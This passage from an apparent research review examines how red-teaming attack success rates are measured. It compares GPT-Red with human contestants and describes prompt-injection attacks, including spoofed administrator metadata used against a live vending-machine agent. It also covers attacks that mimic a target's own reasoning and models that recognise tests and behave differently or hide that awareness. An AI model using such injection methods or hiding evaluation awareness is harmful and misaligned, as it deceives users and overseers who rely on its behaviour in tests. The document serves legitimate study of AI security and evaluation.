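The 13% is hard to interpret, because the contest's data don't fit either of the obvious definitions. It is too high to be the success rate per attempt, since no model in the contest exceeded 8.5%. It also appears too low to be the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a benchmark from the contest, with at most nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario. It includes 109 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.1, so people broke at least 13 of the contest's 41 scenarios, or about 32%. Their share of the scenarios available for GPT-5.1 was probably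 higher, because the model joined only for the second of the two main rounds.

My best guess would be an average over individual human-written attacks.

The 13% would then be the success rate of a typical saved attack. Wallace and colleagues give this reading some support. They describe taking environments that came with human-written attacks, removing those attacks, and having GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red write new ones. If the human figure comes from the removed attacks, it may include many that people wrote for other models, whereas GPT-Red could tailor every attack to GPT-5.1.

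People and GPT-Red also worked under different conditions:

| | People in the contest | GPT-Red in the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Target | GPT-5.1 under a disguised name, with reasoning switched off | GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's internal copy of the contest |
| Effort | Spread over 13 models, with the fewest attempts on GPT-5.1 | All directed at GPT-5.1 |
| Practice | Repeated attempts through a web page | Repeated queries through a tool, then a final attack |
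| Feedback | The agent's response, and a verdict on request | The agent's response and actions, sometimes with word probabilities and judges' comments |
| Time | Part of a two-week period | Depends on computing power |

Some of these differences may have made GPT-Red's task harder. When OpenAI later used the same scenarios to compare its newer models, it ran those models at roughly high reasoning effort. If it did the same with GPT-5.1 here, the target was probably a little more resistant than the one people faced. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on the open model Kimi K2, 35% succeeded with the model's reasoning off and 30% with it on.

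The concealment rule could matter more. Against the more robust models in the contest, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that triggered the harmful action also met the other criteria, such as hiding the action from the user. The same attacks would succeed two to four times as often in a replica without those criteria, so a fair comparison has to apply them in both the contest and the replica.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which hadn't had GPT-Red's special training. It did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better with access. It would be surprising if skilled people with live feedback could only match a model's first blind attempt, so this is another reason to suspect that the 13% understates what good human attackers can do.

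The comparison shows that GPT-Red's attacks on given scenarios can work far more reliably than the average contest entry. OpenAI doesn't claim that GPT-Red is better than people in general, and notes in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. To test whether it beats the best people, OpenAI could give GPT-Red and the top contestants the same target, number of queries and feedback, then report results for each individual as well as for the whole group.

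*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a 2026 contest on the Hack The Box platform, teams using AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more of them. Because the winner depended on the measure, it is useful to report both speed and the number of challenges solved. These were general security challenges, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on language models specifically.

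### The vending machine

GPT-Red's attack on the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office is closer to a real crime than the contest scenarios, because the agent was live and GPT-Red had only partial information about how it worked. The successful attack included false metadata that made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result.

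GPT-Red's results are convincing evidence that the agent was vulnerable. They are weaker evidence of how GPT-Red compares with a human attacker, because OpenAI reports no human attempt at the same three objectives. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation that closely mirrored the real agent and showed which tools the agent used. An outside attacker would have to build such a simulation or practise on the live machine, where the operator might notice.

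### Whether people and models rank targets alike

An attacker model can be useful for comparing targets even if it doesn't predict how often people will succeed. Data from Nasr and colleagues offer a small check of this. When the targets had no defence, the automated search succeeded on 100% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% against GPT-5 mini. People also found GPT-5 mini harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the three challenges that included both models without a defence, 0.2% to 1.4% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 mini, compared with 4.4% to 28.8% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

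The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only a few models with large differences between them. It doesn't show that an attacker model could correctly rank two targets whose ASRs differ by three points.

The agreement is weaker for defences. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt, reduced the search's success rate against GPT-5 mini from 75% to 47%. In the human contest, the success rate against the same model fell from 0.5% to 0.4% with Spotlighting at low reasoning effort, but rose from 0.2% to 0.9% at medium effort. These rates are so low that a few successful submissions could account for the changes. A developer who relied on the search would conclude that Spotlighting helped this model, but couldn't confirm that from the human data.

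A better check would have people and several attacker models attack each of perhaps 20 targets on the same scenarios, then compare how the people and the models rank the targets. Some of the targets should have similar scores, because those are the ones developers most need a test to tell apart.

### The forecast that people will fall behind

Panfilov and colleagues expect human attackers to become less effective as targets grow more capable. Their forecast uses the capability-gap formula from the previous section, with a human attacker who scores 0.898 on MMLU-Pro and never improves. With up to 25 attempts per goal, the median fit gives these ASRs:

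| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted human ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 2% |

The human score is an assumption, and the formula comes from tests in which models did all the attacking. The forecast therefore holds only if people's success depends on the capability gap the same way models' success does, and if current model-driven attacks remain representative of what attackers can do.

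The Indirect Prompt Injection challenge roughly tests the first requirement, because broadly the same people attacked targets of differing ability. If the capability gap mattered as much for people as for models, the more capable targets should have been clearly harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between ASR and scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. With only 13 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the results suggest that safety training currently matters more than general ability for resisting human attackers.

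Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people also learn. A person who finds a trick that works on one goal can try it on the next. In the challenge, one participant contributed a group of attacks based on a single template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes. This kind of learning raises a human attacker's success without any change in general knowledge, so an MMLU-Pro score wouldn't measure it.

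Experience at Gray Swan supports the direction of the forecast, though for different reasons. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) interviewed Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, who recalled that in the first contest, in September 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Developers have since made their models much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it.

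The October 2026 contest offered $300,000 in prizes, up from $40,000 in the earlier challenge. Larger prizes may attract better attackers or lead attackers to work longer. If human attack success rates fall more slowly than forecast, rising prizes could be part of the reason.

### From contestants to criminals

Contestants and paid red teamers are stand-ins for real adversaries. One important difference is that real adversaries choose their own goals. In the Indirect Prompt Injection challenge, the organisers specified the harmful action and where the attacker could place text. A criminal looks for whatever is most profitable and easiest to reach, which the test may not include. An attack success rate that weights every scenario equally could fall by half even if the one scenario criminals care about remained as easy to exploit as before.

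Developers hire people to look for unlisted problems. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists discovering new risks as one purpose of external testing. For example, red teamers found that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's own voice. A test with a fixed list of goals would probably have missed this problem, and an ASR does not measure it.

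Contestants also get information that a criminal would have to discover. In the challenge, they could read the conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who tries again after seeing the agent's response, or who combines a prompt injection with a stolen password or a phone call to an employee.

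The success rate per attempt is especially misleading because a criminal who finds a working attack can reuse it on other victims. Contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts, or about once in every 200. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The 0.5% therefore reflects how hard it is to find an attack more than how often a finished attack will work.

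Suppose a criminal makes 200 attempts in private, finds one attack that works half the time, and sends it to 1,000 people who use the same agent. If every agent reads the message in a similar situation, the attack will hijack about 500 of them.

In practice, the number would probably be much lower, because users' tasks differ, filters may catch repeated messages, and the developer may fix the weakness after the first reports. But none of these factors depends much on the original 0.5%.

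The criminal can also practise on a different model. In the challenge, attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that broke Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker targets, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who develops attacks against a robust model may therefore need few or no practice attempts against the system they want to hijack.

Skill is very unevenly distributed too. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity in the challenge, and each of the four most widely applicable templates came entirely from the attacks of a different person. If one such person shares a template, many less skilled attackers can use it, so the average contestant's success rate would be a poor guide to the risk.

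Real adversaries can also use attacker models, so how people and models perform together may soon matter more than how they compare. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, to keep its attacking skills away from criminals. But GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, also outperformed the human results once it had access to the target. A criminal with a similarly capable model that doesn't refuse could have it search for attacks, and choose the victim and the goal themselves. Testing unaided people would understate this threat, and testing a model alone might too.

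### The incident data that would settle it

The most direct way to validate a benchmark is to check whether attacks in real use succeed more often against targets with higher attack success rates (ASRs) on the benchmark. This requires counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones. Suppose one browser agent has a benchmark ASR of 2% and another has 8%. Over a year, attackers aim 100,000 malicious pages at the first agent and 5,000 at the second, and investigators confirm 40 hijackings of the first and 10 of the second. The success rates are 0.04% and 0.2%, so the second agent is five times as vulnerable, which agrees with the benchmark's ranking. The incident counts alone would have suggested the opposite ranking.

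Differences in detection can change the comparison further. If the first developer notices 80% of successful attacks and the second notices 20%, each agent was actually hijacked 50 times. The success rates are then 0.05% and 1%, a twentyfold difference. To test the benchmark's prediction, researchers would need the number of attempted attacks, an estimate of how many successes went unnoticed, and the exact model and safeguards in use at the time.

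Data on real attacks are scarce partly because victims don't notice a well-hidden attack and so can't report it. Users usually see only an agent's final reply, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that the full logs are often too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. Failed attacks are even less likely to be discovered, but researchers need to count them to calculate a success rate.

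The companies that hold the logs also have reasons to keep them private, because the logs contain customers' emails and documents and could reveal working attacks or embarrass the developer. Even contest data are restricted. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and shared the full set with government institutes in the UK and US, but they published only 95 attacks, all of which had failed to transfer to closed models. Kahn reports that participants in Gray Swan's private contests sign non-disclosure agreements.

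Developers could still run a useful test without publishing their logs. When a company replaces the model behind an agent, it could compare the rate of successful attacks in the weeks before and after. The users and attackers would be mostly the same, which would avoid many of the problems of comparing two products. If the new model's benchmark ASR was half the old model's, the company could check whether the real rate fell by a similar amount. It would need to keep its filters and detection methods unchanged and have enough incidents to detect a difference.

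A company could also collect real malicious pages and emails and replay them against several models in a safe environment. This would show whether a benchmark ranks the models in the same order as real criminals' attacks do. The sample would contain only detected attacks designed for older models, so a new model might look safer than it is. This effect can be large. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the challenge against GPT-5.6, every attack failed, though the judge mistakenly recorded one as a success. GPT-Red could still find new attacks that worked.

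## How much of the threat space the attacker covers

An attack success rate (ASR) summarises the results of the attacks tried in a test. Real adversaries may try others, so a tester also needs to know which attacks the test left out.

A test can have gaps in its goals, its strategies or its channels. The *strategies* are the attacker's methods, such as impersonating a manager or hiding a request inside a story. The *channels* are the routes by which an attack reaches the target, such as a chat message in English or another language, an image, a web page that an agent reads, or a conversation of many turns. In the PIN episode, the attacker model had one goal, tried several strategies and used a single channel. If the shop assistant also accepts photographs of receipts, the episode provides no evidence about whether a doctored photograph would extract the PIN.

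Suppose a test covers 60% of the attacks that the assistant will face in use, and 5% of those succeed. The overall success rate is then between 3%, if every untested attack fails, and 43%, if every untested attack succeeds. More retries within the covered 60% can't narrow that range. An average can also understate what a determined adversary can do. If nine channels have an attack success rate of 1% and a tenth has 60%, the average is 6.9%, but anyone who finds the tenth channel succeeds 60% of the time.

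### Goals that break no rule

Badly chosen goals can make a safe model look dangerous. For example, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods using 160 requests they had written, ten for each of 16 categories. They meant every request to break the usage policies of major AI companies. Yet even when they sent the requests without a jailbreak, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.31 and 0.52, depending on the model. In some categories, such as adult content, it reached 0.8 or more.

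Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many broke no policy, including one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request and was clearly allowed for two. The other seven were borderline.

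Chu and colleagues reported an attack success rate above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. But a model that refused the one clear violation among the ten requests and answered the other nine would score 0.90. Llama 3 refused that request in the example answers that Chu and colleagues published.

Many of the borderline requests asked whether the model *could* do something but left out the details it would need. When one asked for persuasive scripts for phoning constituents, Llama 3 wrote a generic greeting with blanks for the candidate's name and district. That is weak evidence of what it would do for a real campaign that wanted messages aimed at a particular group of voters.

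The detailed review covers only one category, and other readers might disagree about whether a few requests are borderline. Even so, the attack success rate for political activities can't support the conclusion Chu and colleagues drew from it. A tester can avoid this problem by checking every goal against the written policy before the test and requesting exactly what the policy forbids.

Comparisons between categories need even more care. If a target has an attack success rate of 40% for adult content and 10% for hate speech, the adult-content goals may have been easier to achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Comparing the two rates would make sense if both sets of goals were samples of what users actually request, because the rates would then describe how the target behaves in normal use.

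Researchers often have good reasons to leave attack goals out of an evaluation, such as not wanting to generate instructions for biological weapons. But the resulting attack success rate shouldn't be used to argue that the target is safe in general, since the missing goals may be the most harmful ones.

### Why attackers narrow

A low ASR can also reflect a narrow choice of strategies. *OpenRT* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for attacking models that handle text and images, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max often kept the ASR of static attacks below 20%. Adaptive attacks, including those that ran over several turns or used several attacker models, succeeded much more often.

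An adaptive attacker can still have a small repertoire, like the "invisible" attacker of 2022. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied how this happens during reinforcement learning. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals, and the target answered all 1,536 of them. A judge marked each answer 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and this mark was the entire reward. Training made successful attacks more likely and failed ones less likely, and the updated attacker wrote the next batch.

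The strength of each adjustment depended on how the other attacks on the same goal had done. If r is an attack's mark, its weight in training is

A = (r − mean of the 16 marks) / (standard deviation of the 16 marks).

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The formula does not reward variety, so the successes get the same weight whether they use four different strategies or all use the same one. An original attack that almost worked gets the same −0.6 as a hopeless one.

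Small differences in success rate can therefore compound. For example, an attacker might start by using two strategies equally often, one that succeeds 62% of the time and one that succeeds 52% of the time. If each strategy's share of the next batch is proportional to its successes in the last one, the weaker strategy will make up only about 15% of attacks after ten rounds, even though it still works more than half the time.

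To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other goals after every iteration. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, so that similar attacks have similar numbers. Tava then calculated the average distance d between attacks on the same goal, and defined attack diversity retention as

retention = (sum of d over the goals now) / (sum of d over the goals before training).

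A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.5 means that half the spread is gone. Tava ran the training in three ways:

| Set-up | Retention at iteration 12 | Retention at iteration 24 | Training attacks with the most common opening, iterations 21–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target trained too | 0.891 | 0.552 | 83–88% |
| Target frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 80–92% |
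| Target trained too, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 62–77% |

At iteration 12, training the target seemed to have preserved most of the variety. By iteration 24 the advantage had almost disappeared, so the training delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Halving the attacker's learning rate preserved more variety, although that attacker was less successful at the same stage.

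A tester who watched only the attack success rate (ASR) would have missed the narrowing. Before training, at least one of the eight attacks succeeded on 23% of the 26 goals. By iteration 24, this figure was 100% in all three set-ups. When the target was trained too, the attacker reached 92% by iteration 8 and had kept its variety (retention was 1.105). For broad coverage, a tester would have done better to keep that attacker than the one from iteration 24 of the same run.

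Late in the first set-up, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and all others succeeded 52% of the time, the same figures as in the imaginary example above. The other attacks had become rare by then, so a developer who fixed only what the final attacker usually tried could leave many of the weaknesses that the rarer attacks exploited.

The study's main weakness is that it ran each set-up only once, with one random seed. The first two set-ups were identical until after iteration 2, but their retention already differed by 0.16 by then. In three earlier runs with a trained target, retention at iteration 12 was between 0.70 and 0.76, so the 0.891 was probably high by chance. The frozen run's 0.496 is still well below all four. The study also used only one embedding model and one judge. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand, so the attacker may have settled on a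 style that fools the judge.

Tava suspects that the success-only reward causes the narrowing. The formula makes this plausible, and successful attacks were less varied than the whole batch from the first iteration onwards. But Tava didn't test this directly by changing the reward. The study is also a weak test of whether a strong, adapting target would keep an attacker varied. Each update to the target was small, and the attacker's success rate kept rising during training, so the attacker was under little pressure to change its main approach. Liu and colleagues also trained the attacker and target together but saw less narrowing, possibly because their target adapted more.

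### Training against many targets

In preliminary experiments for OpenAI's GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker facing a single target often converged on a narrow class of strategies, even though the target was learning too. Using many targets reduced this problem, especially when the targets were robust to different types of attack.

A made-up example shows why training on several targets can help. Suppose strategy A works 60% of the time on the first target and 5% on the second, while B works 10% of the time on the first and 50% on the second. An attacker that trains only on the first target will settle on A. An attacker that trains on both but can't tell them apart will also settle on A, because its average is slightly higher (32.5% against 30%). But if the attacker can identify its target by sending test messages, it can use A on the first and B on the second, and succeed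 55% of the time. Training on several targets therefore helps most when the attacker can probe them first, as GPT-Red can.

To check whether GPT-Red tailored its attacks to each target, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine frozen targets and then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the other targets, which suggests that GPT-Red had tailored them. But it might still have relied on one attack for each target. A tester with a single new model needs varied attacks against that model, and the experiment didn't measure this variety. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks looked very diverse within the same scenario, but they give no figure.

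They also found that GPT-Red follows examples and general guidance about which strategy to use. A tester could therefore assign a fixed number of attempts to each of, say, ten strategies, so that coverage wouldn't depend on which strategies the attacker tends to choose. This would ensure that every strategy on the list is tried, but the tester has to come up with the list.

### Ways to measure coverage

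The most direct way to measure coverage is to sort attacks into a taxonomy of strategies and count the attacks of each type. Tava summarises the counts with a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares. Four equally common types give an index of 0.25, and dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of types. In one of the three earlier runs, the index fell from 0.400 to 0.277 during training, so the effective number of types rose from 2.5 to 3.6. The average embedding distance between attacks of the same type on the same goal also fell, from 0.208 to 0.130. The attacker was spreading its attempts over more types but varying them less within each type, and a tester using only one of these measures would have missed one of these changes. A taxonomy also can't count strategies that nobody has thought to include.

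Embedding distance doesn't need a list of attack types, but it is also affected by features of the text other than strategy, such as length. Attacks grew longer during Tava's training, and adjusting for length raised the final retention in the first set-up from 0.552 to 0.68. A different embedding model might also give different results.

Comparing the words directly is a worse way to measure how varied the attacks are. Tava measured how many three-word sequences the attacks on each goal had in common. That number barely changed in any set-up, even as most attacks came to share an opening, because the attacks were worded differently but followed much the same pattern. A filter for near-duplicates would have kept almost all of them, and a tester could have reported thousands of "unique" attacks that tested the target in nearly the same way.

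Another approach is to measure how evenly an attacker's successes are spread across types of harm. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to the attack success rates for 12 risk categories, so a lower index means a more even spread. Their attack method had the lowest index against all six targets when it used the stronger of two attacker models, but it still failed against most of them in the hate category.

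This index partly duplicates the attack success rate. Crescendo, run with the stronger attacker model against GPT-4o mini, succeeded on 2.2% of one set of goals and 26.7% of a much smaller set, or about six successes in total. Six successes can't cover all 12 categories, however varied the attacks are. A high score also doesn't require varied strategies, because one trick that works equally well in every category would score perfectly.

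Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they haven't seen, and testers could borrow their methods. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a tester collects 100 successful attacks and five types appear only once, the next success has an estimated 5% chance of being a new type.

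An estimate of missing attack types based on those seen only once covers just what *this* attacker would find if it carried on in the same way. If the attacker narrows its search, fewer types will appear only once, so the estimate will fall and coverage will seem more complete. Comparing the lists of two attackers helps. If one finds 20 types of successful attack, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five remain to be found. This assumes that the two attackers search independently. If both learned from the same published jailbreaks, their lists will overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, and the estimate will be too low. A person and a model would therefore be a better pair than two similar models.

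### Searching for variety

Testers can also build variety into the search. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, keeps a grid with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. Each cell holds the best attack so far. The attacker model modifies existing attacks to fill or improve the cells, and a new attack competes only with the one already in its cell. A very successful style therefore can't displace the others, as it can when the attacker is rewarded only for success.

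The designers choose the grid, though, so the search is limited to styles that fit it. A grid of text attacks in English could be full and still contain no attack that uses an image.

Later methods reward attacks for being different from earlier ones, which removes the need for a fixed grid. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that don't work. To address this, OpenAI had a capable model brainstorm a wide range of goals, then trained an attacker with rewards for both success and novelty. The result depends on how the system measures novelty. If it uses embedding distance, an attacker can earn the novelty reward by changing the subject or length of an attack while keeping the same strategy.

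Automated search sometimes finds new strategies. An early version of GPT-Red discovered that it could write text resembling the target's own reasoning, which the target then treated as its own conclusions. OpenAI reports that these attacks had success rates above 95% against GPT-5.1. Other researchers found the same type of attack at about the same time. A tester who ran a broad set of older attacks on GPT-5.1 could have reported a low ASR. Every measure of variety above could also have indicated good variety, because none of them can detect that a type of attack is missing from the data.

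### Gaps between channels

Safety training in one channel may not carry over to another. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) found weaknesses by presenting requests in different forms with the same meaning, such as a translation, a series of messages or several images. This design is useful for testing coverage because, if the goal and content stay the same and only the channel changes, a higher attack success rate is probably due to the channel.

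But the judge has to work equally well in each channel. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target's standing instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. An attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the reply as a violation. A tester comparing languages on this task might conclude that the target was less safe in Chinese, when the real problem was an ambiguous rule.

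GPT-Red covers some kinds of attack better than others. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it was trained less on images, conversations over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* also reports that it is weak at long exchanges and at hiding instructions in images, and that human testers still catch things it misses. A low attack success rate from GPT-Red is therefore better evidence that a model resists a text injection in a single web page than that it resists a patient user who spends an hour steering the conversation.

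GPT-Red's threat model also leaves out attacks that span several tool responses. In the indirect injection scenarios, the attacker can change either one tool response, such as an email or a search result, or a limited set of files. A criminal might send an email and a calendar invitation that each look harmless but together mislead the agent. GPT-Red could excel at every scenario in its training without having been trained on this kind of attack.

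OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red. The case for using people in long conversations was especially clear in 2024. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (Li et al., 2024) tested defences that held automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. People who could use several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time, producing 537 jailbreaks that averaged about five messages each. Li and colleagues also pooled six automated attacks, counting a goal as achieved if any of them succeeded, so the gap wasn't due to one badly chosen attacker.

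The people in that study could attack over several turns and may also have been more skilled, so it doesn't show that a model given the same number of turns would have done as badly as the single-turn automated attacks. Automated attackers such as Crescendo now work over many turns too. But Li and colleagues' catalogue of tactics came from dozens of commercial human red-teaming projects, and the automated single-turn attacks of the time could not have produced those that depend on a conversation.

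People have also found attack strategies outside text. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, human testers identified "visual synonyms", in which a user requests something permitted that looks like something forbidden, such as ketchup in place of blood. An attacker model that read only the target's text, not its images, could not have told that this worked.

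It is hard to show that an attacker model could never have found a given jailbreak strategy unaided. Current models' training data probably includes many human jailbreaks, so when a model uses a known one, a tester can't easily tell whether the model devised it independently or reproduced it from that data. Testers could run a fairer test by withholding strategies that people discovered after the attacker's training data ended, letting the attacker work on the same targets, and counting how many of those strategies it rediscovers.

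OpenAI combines human and automated attacks by giving GPT-Red an attack that a person devised and having it search for variations. The model's persistence lets it explore that strategy thoroughly. However, the attack success rate (ASR) then also reflects, in part, which human attacks the testers supplied. If next year's test starts from a longer list of human attacks, its ASR could rise even if neither the target nor the attacker model has changed.

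## Whether the target can tell that the attack is a test

A target that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would with a real user, which makes the measured attack success rate (ASR) too low. Suppose an attacker would succeed on 20% of goals against an unsuspecting target. If the target recognises 40% of the episodes as tests and refuses every time, the measured ASR falls to 12%, assuming those episodes are as hard as the rest. Real attackers who don't leave the same clues would still succeed 20% of the time.

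An attacker model can reveal the test by writing unlike a real user. If it also simulates the target's tools, it has to invent every order, file and email, and these may contradict each other. In the shop example, the assistant might look up the same order twice and get two different delivery dates.

Anthropic left the full results of one test suite out of its safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did so in all three of the suite's basic scenarios.

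### How Petri runs a test

Much of the research on this problem uses Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The tester writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the attacker model plays a user at the start of a manic episode and tries to get the target to support destructive plans.

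The attacker model in Petri, called the *auditor*, does more than the attackers in PAIR or TAP. It can write the target's system prompt, define its tools, send the user's messages and make up the results of the target's tool calls. A judge then scores the transcript for tendencies such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. These scores are grades on a scale, not ASRs, but a target that recognises the test can distort them in the same way.

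The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, which it often does after the target refuses or mentions a test. Counting only the last branch would therefore underestimate how often the target became suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports separate figures for the last branch of each conversation, for any branch, and for the average over branches for this reason.

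Petri's third version separates the auditor from the target, so that testers can change one without the other. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer.

### Mentioning a test, recognising it and reacting to it

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

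- The target *mentions* that it may be in a test. A judge can search for such remarks, but needs access to the target's reasoning as well as its replies.
- The target *can tell* when somebody asks. The tester needs transcripts of both tests and real use, to check whether the target separates them better than chance.
- The target *behaves differently* because it has recognised the test. The tester needs to change whether the target recognises the test while keeping the request the same.

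A model can get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was much less aware of tests.

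A low count can also mean that the tester couldn't see the target's reasoning. Souly and colleagues found no cases where GPT-5 mentioned being tested, but they had no access to its reasoning.

In an influential 2025 study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues tested whether models can recognize evaluations, partly by loading a finished conversation into a model's context and asking whether it had been one. Souly and colleagues later reused this method. In the 2025 study, frontier models did well above chance. But the question itself raises the possibility of a test, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model suspected one during the conversation.

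A tester could instead look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test, but current methods are unreliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity using three families of methods, including ten simple classifiers. None worked reliably, even though the model seemed to rely on fairly obvious cues.

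### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes two studies with different results on whether mentioning a test changes a model's behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that it had little causal effect on the answers of open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on one safety benchmark. In a further experiment, training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer without any mention of a test.

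Editing a model's internals to find out whether it can tell that an attack is a test can change more than the model's awareness. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found neurons whose activity differed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test. The rate of such mentions ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level reduced it to at most 1.4%.

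In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, refusals fell too, but the drop overstates how much awareness of the test matters. About half of it came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, so the edit had partly switched off the model's tendency to refuse. Written mentions of the test explained only 4–10% of the drop.

An unrealistic test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, in which more realistic environments, together with fewer nudges to misbehave, reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

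### Measuring realism

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by giving a judge model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asking which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the tests from real use.

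When models are asked about one transcript at a time, they sometimes mistake real use for a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, confidently labelled some of the first author's real coding sessions as evaluations. Comparing pairs of transcripts avoids this problem.

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues published win rates for newer models on 149 Petri scenarios, with a copy of each target as the judge. They also tested a remedy called critique refinement, in which a copy of the target criticises several drafts of each auditor action, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the most realistic one.

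| Target | Standard Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 almost always picked out the test when asked, but very rarely mentioned one during the tests. Part of the difference may be because the judges could read its reasoning in only some of the transcripts.

A win rate of 1% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 recognised 99% of the tests while taking them. The judge knows that one of the two transcripts is a test and can read both to the end, whereas the target sees one conversation as it unfolds and nobody has told it to look for a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat mentions as a lower bound on awareness and the ability to pick out tests as closer to an upper bound. For GPT-5.5, the range between the two is very wide.

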